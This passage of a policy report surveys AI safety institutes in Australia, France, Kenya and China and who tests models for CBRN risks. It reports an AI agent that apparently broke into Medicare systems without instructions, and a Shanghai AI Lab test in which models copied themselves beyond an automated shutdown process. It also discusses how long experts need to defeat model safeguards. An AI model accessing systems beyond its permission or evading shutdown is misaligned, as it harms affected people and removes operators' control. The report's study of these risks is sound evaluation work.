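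A better-funded institute probably would not have prevented the breach by testing models before release. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online when it shouldn't. This suggests that the agent was running on a model still in training. Testers who receive a finished model a few weeks before its launch do not see that stage.

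The inquiry's cross-party committee seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, it recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. It also wanted companies to give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The government has been encouraging companies to train models there, partly because it expects this to give it more influence over them. But the condition would not give the agencies access to models trained elsewhere, such as in Texas.

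### From adviser to official tester

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate for mandatory safety rules and a new AI regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke the rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out these checks.

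The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. The companies would have to secure their systems throughout development, manage serious risks and publish their safety frameworks, among other duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government set no start date and no threshold for what counts as a frontier model.

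The law firm also describes the institute's role more narrowly, as providing technical expertise and oversight to the regulator. Private evaluators could then do most of the testing while the institute checked their work, whereas Information Age's version would require the institute to have enough staff to assess every covered model itself. The bill will have to specify which role the government intends.

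Either way, Australia's plan separates testing from punishment, much as Korea does. It would go further than Korea on access, because a company could be penalised for refusing an evaluation. The institute could remain a technical organisation and rely on another body's legal powers for access to models, though companies might become as wary of its staff as of the AI Office's.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of the breach. One is to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from doing harm. Hacking laws generally depend on a person's intent to break in, which is hard to prove when an agent did so without instructions. The new offence would depend on how careful the company was rather than what it intended. The federal police said in November that they had received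 no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through safety institutes in other countries.

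That would spare Australia the cost of keeping its own people in San Francisco. It could also help UK AISI, since a company that turned the British testers away would have to satisfy Australia in some other way. It would not help if a foreign government blocked access. The committee heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access to advanced models even between close allies, which is roughly what happened to Britain in September.

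The committee also recommended that regulators should not be able to fine a company based on information it was required to report about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The rule would make companies more willing to look for and report breaches, though it may look lenient after OpenAI's three months of silence. The government only knows about the breach because the company responsible reported it, and a company that expects a fine for every honest report has a reason not to look closely at what its agents are doing.

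None of this has changed the institute's powers yet. The government expects to give more details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, developers can refuse the institute access without penalty.

Its resources are a more immediate problem. In October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day reviewing its records for misbehavior by its agents. At that rate, the institute's future annual budget of A$7.9 million would last 11 days. The committee recommended more funding for the institute. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to do the tests, and the announcement of 10 November did not say.

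### France: a federation of existing laboratories

The French institute, INESIA, brings together four existing organisations, and the government did not create a new legal body for it. It was officially inaugurated on 31 January 2025 (LNE, 2025). INESIA is led by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, so it is closer to the security services than the institutes of Canada or Singapore are.

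Each member brings something different:

- ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency.
- Inria is the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE is the national laboratory for measurement and testing.
- PEReN is a team of data specialists who help French regulators examine digital platforms.

The four members hold most of the money and staff, and most of their employees do not work on frontier AI. Their combined headcount would be large, but it would not show how many people could test a new model at short notice. Priorities are also harder to set because each member has other work and its own management.

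LNE has the longest testing record of the four. It has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. That averages about 100 a year, far more than any of the institutes described so far have reported. But many of these evaluations must predate modern chatbots. A typical early language system did one job, such as transcribing speech, and a laboratory can test that against a fixed set of correct answers. It is much harder to find out what a general-purpose model might do for someone with bad intentions.

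Some of that experience still applies to AI testing. Measurement laboratories are used to checking whether a second team would get the same result and how much of a difference between two products is instrument error, both of which AI testers often neglect.

INESIA has no power to demand a model from a developer. ANSSI supervises the cyber defences of important French organisations, but that role does not include inspecting an AI company's unreleased models. France needs a national power less than the other four countries do, because the EU's AI Office can demand access to models under the EU AI Act. INESIA could supply some of the technical expertise that the AI Office lacks. It is also well placed to build a working relationship with Mistral AI, the leading French developer.

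### Kenya: a member of the Network, but with what behind it?

Kenya is the only African country among the Network's ten members. It did not sign the Seoul statement in May 2024, but it was a member when the Network launched that November.

A country can belong to the Network without having an institute, because the Network lists countries and the EU as members, not organisations. Australia belonged for a year before it announced an institute of its own. Kenya's membership is evidence that its government takes part in the Network's work, but not that the country has a budget, a team or computers for testing models, and the government does not appear to have publicised any of these.

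Kenyan authorities have some power over foreign technology companies. The Data Protection Act of 2019 governs the use of personal data, and in August 2023 the government suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. Those powers might apply to a chatbot that misused Kenyans' data, but they would not let an official examine a model before its release.

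The Network's guide to automated evaluations offers a new member a cheap way to start testing. In these evaluations, software puts questions to a model and usually a second model grades the answers. The guide is for testers with limited money who use existing question sets. They should first decide exactly what they want to measure, then check that the questions suit that purpose and are not so easy that every good model gets nearly all of them right. They should also try different ways of asking, because a badly worded prompt may hide what a model can do.

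The guide also recommends checking the automatic grader against human judgement. Suppose a Kenyan team tests a chatbot on 500 health questions in Swahili and asks nurses to check 100 of the grades. If the nurses agree with 90 of them, the grader's true agreement rate probably lies between 83% and 94%. At 90%, the chatbot's score could be off by up to ten percentage points if the grader's mistakes all went the same way. A five-point lead over a rival chatbot would then be weak evidence that it was better until the nurses had checked more answers.

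The public version of a chatbot would be enough for this, as with local-language tests in India. The guide does not cover safeguards testing, uplift studies or most of the difficulties specific to testing agents. A team that followed it could learn whether a model gives Kenyans good medical advice, but would need other methods to find out how easily someone could misuse the model.

### Which of the five are operational

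The table applies the same definition of "operational" as before.

| Country | Host | Money per year | What developers must provide | Operational in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | University research centre, with IMDA | A share of the centre's S$50 million grant | Nothing | Yes |
| Canada | Federal industry department | C$10 million | Nothing | Probably |
| Australia | Branch of the industry department | About A$7.5 million | Nothing yet; bill due in 2027 | Not quite |
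| France | Four existing state bodies | Mostly in the members' own budgets | Nothing to INESIA; EU law applies | Through its members |
| Kenya | No institute publicly identified | Unknown | Nothing before release | Not shown |

Canada probably passes because its institute has had two years of funded work and has taken part in the Network's joint tests. Australia's institute has a general manager and a working branch, but it does not appear to have published a test or method of its own. It contributes to the Network's guide, as all members do, but counting that guide would make the definition meaningless because a country could then pass without having an institute. France is borderline because it passes only if LNE's work counts as INESIA's, which seems fair since INESIA is little more than its members.

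Singapore and France have the clearest specialities. Singapore focuses on whether AI applications work properly in use, such as a bank's chatbot answering in Malay. Larger institutes give this less attention and concentrate on how the newest models could be misused. None of them can match the years of experience that France's LNE has in measuring AI systems, although INESIA has yet to show how useful that experience is for testing frontier models.

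The regulatory team at Australia's institute is supposed to check whether other agencies have acted on the risks it passes to them. This task is unusual, costs little and needs no access to models.

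## China: binding rules in one place and safety testing in another

China does not belong to the Network, but it controls AI releases more tightly than any member in one respect. A company must satisfy the internet regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The regulator mainly checks whether the chatbot's answers break content rules. State-backed laboratories test for hacking and loss of control, but they can't order a developer to do anything.

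### An association that borrows its members' staff

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment described it as China's "self-described counterpart" to the British and American institutes. Its Chinese name translates as a research network, which is a more accurate description.

The newsletter AI Safety in China, from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, lists eight founding members:

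- Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories: Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two government-affiliated think tanks: CCID and CAICT, which is part of the industry ministry

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted the absence of two groups, a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance and a similarly named group in Shanghai. Both had started only months earlier, and either might have seemed an obvious choice for a national institute.

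CnAISDA does not appear to have published a budget, a headcount or a legal mandate. Its members do the work. For example, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua institute organised its side event at the Paris summit, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association* (2025). Early in 2025 the association claimed government backing, but no official had publicly endorsed it. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem to be set up to test frontier models itself.

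It has since done some work within China, hosting the first plenary on AI safety at the country's World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Chinese companies also renewed, under its name, safety commitments they had first made through CAICT. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek did not join the second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier set of commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

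Under this report's definition, CnAISDA is operational only if its members' tests count as its own. France's INESIA also qualifies through its members' tests, but the French government gave it a lead agency and a public role as the national institute. The case for CnAISDA is weaker because Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its tests under its own name.

### How Apple got its number

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must assess and file any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026). They must also respect "core socialist values" and avoid banned content. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and requires the provider to explain its training data and algorithms.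 Article 21 lets officials issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

Apple needed a national filing for Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its devices, because it was offering its own service. Providers start a national filing through the regulator's local office. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing, which covers only phones, on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If that is the date Apple applied, the process took almost 13 months.

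The features also use Alibaba's Qwen models, which already had a filing number. On 29 September several iPhones received new network licences that listed the filing numbers for Apple's service and two of Alibaba's. In November Apple had to extend its filing to tablets and laptops, as a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) shows. The regulator therefore tracks services and the devices people use them on. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities would care much more about a change of model than a change of device.

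If Apple had simply connected its phones to a model already on file, registering with the local office would have been enough. Either way, a provider must prominently display the model's name and number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported a national total of 346 in March 2025. The regulator added 133 in September and October 2026, more than two a day, which leaves little time for a long investigation of each one.

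### What the filing test measures

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out the expected test in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003. The provider can run the test itself or hire someone else to. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and the model is tested on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

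The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

The test measures how often a model gives a forbidden answer, and a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. A harmless model could fail because of what it wrote about politics. The test does not measure what somebody could achieve with the model's help over several weeks, or what an AI agent might do with access to a computer network, so a model that is excellent at hacking could pass easily. The rule covers services that might influence the public, so it does not apply to a powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

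Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities were still focused mainly on information security and political content. Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, so they had little reason to test for risks the regulator didn't ask about. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek a failing grade, along with America's xAI and France's Mistral.

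The regulator's interests may be widening. According to a 10 September headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. TC260 published a third version of its safety governance framework that month, but the framework is guidance, and the regulator mentioned no new tests when it published its latest filing totals in November. In April, the regulator and four other agencies issued a binding rule on AI companions. The rule has been in force since 15 July and, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in *AI Safety in China*, covers services that offer "continuous emotional interaction".

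### What Shanghai's laboratory has tested

Shanghai AI Laboratory does similar work to UK AISI. Its July 2025 paper, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), reports tests of 18 models, eight of them Chinese. The tests covered seven risks, including hacking, manipulation and AI systems that copy themselves. The lab ran some of its general ability tests with Inspect, UK AISI's free software.

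The laboratory set two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger protections and a controlled release. A model that crosses the "red line" should not be developed or released further until the risk falls. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

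The laboratory set these thresholds itself, so crossing one has no legal effect. The updated edition of February 2026, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, covers five of the seven risks and includes no new biological or chemical tests.

Its hacking test, PACEbench, has 32 simulated environments. In 17 the agent attacks a single machine with one known flaw. Seven contain several machines, some of which may be secure, and five require the agent to break into one machine to reach the next. The last three put a firewall in front of the target. The agent gets five attempts at each task, and the total score runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for seven of the ten models:

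| Model | One machine | Several machines | Chained attack | Behind a firewall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu, now Z.ai) | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
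| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |

The best Chinese model scored a little over half as high as Claude. British and American testers have also found Chinese models worse at hacking than the best American ones, so the laboratory doesn't seem to have inflated the Chinese models' scores.

Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table shows three models doing so in one of three tasks. If the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, though the ranking stays the same. The scores for several machines and for chained attacks also don't fit the scoring formula. If a model can only pass or fail each task, an average over seven tasks can be 0.14 but not 0.05, and an average over five can be 0.2 but not 0.067. The laboratory probably gave partial credit that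 the formula doesn't include.

The main finding was also soon outdated. None of the models could complete the longest chained attack, and Liu and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning was beyond current AI. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step attack. The two tests are different. The laboratory also stopped its agents after 150 steps, and a low limit can make a model look safer than it is.

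The self-copying test used the older set of models from 2025. Each model had to keep an online service running while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. Starting more copies in the same place helped only briefly, and a model succeeded only if it set up a separate deployment that the process would not shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of runs without its extended reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Mistral's model made copies in every run but never succeeded.

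This shows that an agent with an ordinary maintenance job and too much access can copy itself beyond its operators' control. It doesn't really show that the models wanted to survive, because their instructions told them to keep the service available by taking "appropriate measures". Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in only 20% of runs but made too many copies in 80%, which could disrupt other services on the same machines.

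Concordia AI, which helped write the laboratory's framework, also tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI is not a founding member of the association.

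CAICT comes closest to connecting the testers with the government. It invited companies to register for safety assessments in June and July 2026, offering certificates to participants and publication of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has also added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. But the assessments are voluntary, and CAICT belongs to a different part of government from the internet regulator.

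No published rule in China obliges the internet regulator to act when Shanghai AI Laboratory finds that a model is dangerous. In Korea, testers and enforcers share a ministry, and the EU's AI Office both tests and enforces. However, China already requires companies to complete a test before launching a public service, which neither Korea nor the EU does. Adding hacking or biology to that test would probably be easier than creating a new testing requirement.

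### What outsiders cannot verify

The regulator publishes the names and numbers of services that complete filing, but not their scores. Outsiders can't tell how many services fail, how often officials repeat a company's tests, or whether they have ever stopped a model because of a frontier risk.

It is also unclear whether Chinese testers see models before release. The models in the Shanghai laboratory's 2026 edition were all available by the end of January, so their inclusion doesn't show early access. The security ministries and the army have a stake in frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and any of them could be testing models in secret. The NSA could be doing the same in the United States, but the American government has at least published the order that sets up its classified process.

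Foreign testers can check the models themselves more easily. Anyone can download six of the eight Chinese models in the 2026 edition, and US CAISI needed no permission to test GLM-5.2. Closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-max cannot be downloaded, so outsiders can test them only with whatever protections the developer has put on the public version.

### Talks with Washington

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contain no promise to test models together.

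Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went a little further in November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could help both countries' testers avoid mistakes, such as stopping an agent too early during a test. But sharing methods is a much smaller step than sharing results, and neither government would have to give the other access to an unreleased model.

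AI Safety in China reported that a body close to China's internet regulator had made a more ambitious proposal for shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, and for emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. No official statement from the autumn talks adopted these ideas.

The incident channel is more concrete. Each side would promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But Washington can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI took three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and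 who the contacts on each side would be.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions joint testing or a completed incident channel.

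Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Even if they wanted joint testing, they would have to decide who should do it. Asia Society listed nine American and nine Chinese bodies involved in frontier AI policy, and found that Beijing still lacked "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". CnAISDA is on the Chinese list, but it would need to use another organisation's laboratory.

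## Who tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

UK AISI appears to have published more about testing AI models for chemical and biological risks than any other national institute. A few others have run such tests or plan to. Very little is public about testing for radiological and nuclear risks, even in the United States, where the Energy Department's weapons laboratories employ many of the people best able to do it.

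### How the tests work

The simplest test is a set of exam questions. Testers give the questions to specialists first, then compare each model's score with the specialists'. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or comparable experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the biology experts, or roughly 61% of the available marks (0.38 × 1.6). That is impressive on such hard questions, but the model still missed about 39% of the marks.

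Laboratory work takes longer than answering a question, so testers also give models long tasks, such as writing a complete plan for an experiment. Specialists can grade the plans, but UK AISI uses two AI models to score each one from 1 to 10. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and could not work. To check the scores, researchers carried out some of the plans in a laboratory.

Uplift trials test whether a model helps beginners, because a plan that a specialist finds excellent may be useless to a beginner. They need a comparison group with only the internet, because much of what a model tells a beginner is also online. In UK AISI's written trial, people without a scientific background had to plan a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the comparison group's odds of producing a workable plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

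Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the other group did, a success rate 2.7 times as high.

Safeguards testers record how long a skilled attacker needs to get past a model's protections, and whether the answers the attacker then gets are as accurate as an unprotected model's. In May 2026 The Star described four experts in London trying to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon after it had declined.

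### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence on uplift in a real laboratory comes from a trial that no government institute ran. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

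The study randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to a group that had the internet only. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The models ran without the extra filters that developers use to catch dangerous exchanges. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

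Four people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). So few people finished in either group that the result isn't evidence that the models made anyone worse at the tasks, or strong evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would finish without a model and 40% with one.

If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting that effect with a one-sided test at the 5% threshold. It would have needed just over 300 people in each group for an 80% chance.

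The partial results look better for the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and was significant. But that comparison leaves out people who gave up, and having a model might affect who gives up. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group had got that far.

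With all tasks pooled, people with a model were an estimated 1.4 times or so as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result, but the 85.5% probability of some benefit is hard to dismiss.

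Models that do very well in exams helped so little at the bench partly because they often gave wrong details in the task that depended most on exact information, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice the errors. Another reason is that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people in the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while people in the internet group increasingly believed that a model would have helped them.

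Tests done on a computer have shown much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. The novices with AI models beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices weren't using them to their full ability.

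*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems right, though the figures of 4.16 and 1.4 measure different things, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful. The review also argues that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. If so, trials with beginners leave out a group that should worry governments more.

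Neither study shows how much the models of late 2026 would help. The newest models in the laboratory trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Since then models have become much more capable, and people increasingly use them as agents that can search, run software and check their own work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the software added to a model for this purpose can make the system more capable than the model alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

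The trial also left out obstacles that a beginner would face with any model. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, and some tasks were simpler than in real life, so even a large effect would not have shown that a beginner could complete the whole process alone. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used the older model o1 and was too small to give a statistically significant result.

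### What UK AISI has found

In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than UK AISI's biology experts on the institute's open-ended questions. They first beat the experts at the beginning of 2024. In mid-2024, a model gave better advice than experts for the first time on experiments that had gone wrong, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model that the institute tested could do so. The best model scored about 83%, compared with 44% for the experts. From mid-2025, models could also beat experts at giving advice based on photographs of the experiment.

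In the laboratory trial, two-fifths of the people with AI models never uploaded a picture, so better image skills would not have helped them.

UK AISI's own laboratory studies seemed more worrying than Hong and colleagues' trial. The institute reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But without the success rate of a comparison group, these results don't show how much the model helped. People who use a model more may also be more persistent. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between model use and success in cell culture and did not find one.

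The institute offers less evidence about chemistry than about biology. Its evidence on chemical weapons is little more than scores on exam questions, where models' chemistry results were quickly catching up with their biology results. The long tasks, the trial of written plans and the best-known safeguards tests all concerned biology.

The roughly 40-fold rise in the time needed to defeat a model's safeguards, which ministers publicised in December 2025, also came from tests of biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer requests for help with such misuse, and more than seven hours with a second model released six months later. Developers have put particular effort into this area, and UK AISI often found it much easier to get past the safeguards for other kinds of request. The improvement therefore may not extend to chemical, radiological or nuclear questions.

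Hours of expert time may also have become a less reliable measure of how well a model is defended. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that defeats the best-defended systems. If software can do part of the attacker's work, someone with the right program may need much less time to break a model that takes an expert seven hours.

The institute has more recently extended its work from chatbots to specialised models trained on biological data. On 26 October 2026 it published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed risky material from the training data. The filtering worked and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but its effect might not last if someone else trained the models further.

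A second study, published the same day, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Some developers share such tools only with approved users, which offers less protection if an agent can make a working copy from the scientific paper describing the tool.

According to a recruitment notice, the AI Security Institute's Chem Bio team covers scientific research and chemical and biological misuse, and includes virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists as well as software engineers. Neither the subjects listed in the notice nor the testing areas listed in the Trends Report include radiological or nuclear risks.

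The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) sets out the government's plans to publish a second Trends Report by July 2027 and to look at options for legislation on AI-enabled biological risks "as soon as parliamentary time allows". The government also plans to decide whether the guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA should become law. A legal requirement would add a check when someone buys the DNA, however capable the available AI models are. Ministers under Keir Starmer made these plans, and Burnham's government may change them.

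### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, but it will mainly use AI models, and its published mission does not include testing them for danger. Its first two jobs are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's announcement, republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*.

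The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will also work with the lab.

These contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly services that the companies sell, so their stated value could be well above what they cost to provide. They would still be useful to a laboratory that wants to run frontier models on large amounts of biological data. But the lab would find it awkward to investigate its own suppliers, which is one reason to leave the testing with UK AISI.

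The lab's remit may grow. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that the lab would help identify risks, including those from more powerful AI systems, but that details of its remit had yet to emerge. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, saw the lab as part of a strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing government departments. If the lab and UK AISI both end up studying the biological risks of AI, ministers will have to decide which one developers should deal with. For now the lab adds to Britain's defences against an outbreak but does not change UK AISI's testing capacity.

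### The United States and its weapons laboratories

US CAISI's mandate covers biosecurity and chemical weapons, and NIST's consortium has a working group on chemical and biological security. The June 2026 order adds nothing to this coverage because its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities.

The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, has the nuclear expertise. In November 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce called TRAINS with several departments and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Its announced subjects included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, which made the United States unusual in publicly assigning all four to testers.

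The Energy Department has also worked directly with a developer. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter for dangerous nuclear questions that it had built with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the weapons stockpile. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, so the company could build the filter and block certain conversations without learning the secrets that made them dangerous.

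That arrangement may improve safety more than publishing a score would. But it means the organisation best qualified to judge nuclear risk is outside US CAISI, so the centre's published evaluations are a poor guide to what the government knows.

### The European Union: a risk that developers must assess

The EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory with a high-risk model to assess all four CBRN risks. Signatories must consider whether the model could help people carry out an attack they could not otherwise manage, and whether it could make an attack worse.

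The AI Office checks the developers' work with help from contractors. It has not published a CBRN evaluation of any model.

The EU has no weapons laboratories, so the office would have to rely on a member state for classified nuclear expertise. France, the only member with nuclear weapons, might answer a narrow question about a model, but it seems very unlikely to give the office a set of test questions and answers.

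### Plans and first tests in Asia

Korea AISI lists help with chemical or biological weapons among its example risks, but appears to have published no scores on either.

Japan's institute plans to test whether AI models help users with chemical and biological weapons. If parliament passes the new AI bill, somebody will also need to test whether providers effectively block answers about weapons of mass destruction. The institute would be well suited to do this if it gets the staff.

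None of the 13 research projects that India has funded for its planned institute is clearly about CBRN.

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a test in which it could not rule out that most models had crossed its lower warning threshold for biological and chemical risks. The test failed to show that the models were safe, but that does not mean they were dangerous. The results date from July 2025, so they do not cover any model released in 2026.

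Concordia AI also monitors both risks. The test that Chinese law requires before a public launch does not measure uplift.

### Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya

The five smaller members are best known for work on subjects other than CBRN. Canada could be funding some CBRN research that doesn't carry its institute's name.

France is the most likely of the five to have access to relevant expertise, because the state employs scientists to maintain its nuclear weapons. But those scientists would have to come from outside INESIA's four member organisations.

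In the table, "not established" means that the subject does not appear in the body's best-known plans and tests. The body may still do such work.

| Body | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Exam questions and advice tests, with results | The same, plus long tasks, human trials and safeguards tests | Not established |
| EU AI Office | Developers must assess; contractors help the office | Developers must assess; contractors help the office | Developers must assess; contractors help the office |
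| US CAISI | In mandate; consortium working group | In mandate; consortium working group | Taskforce with the national laboratories, 2024 |
| Korea AISI | Listed as an example risk | Listed as an example risk | Not established |
| Japan AISI | Tests planned | Tests planned | Not established |
| India's planned institute | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Singapore AISI | Not established | Not established | Not established |
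| Canada's CAISI | Not established | Not established | Not established |
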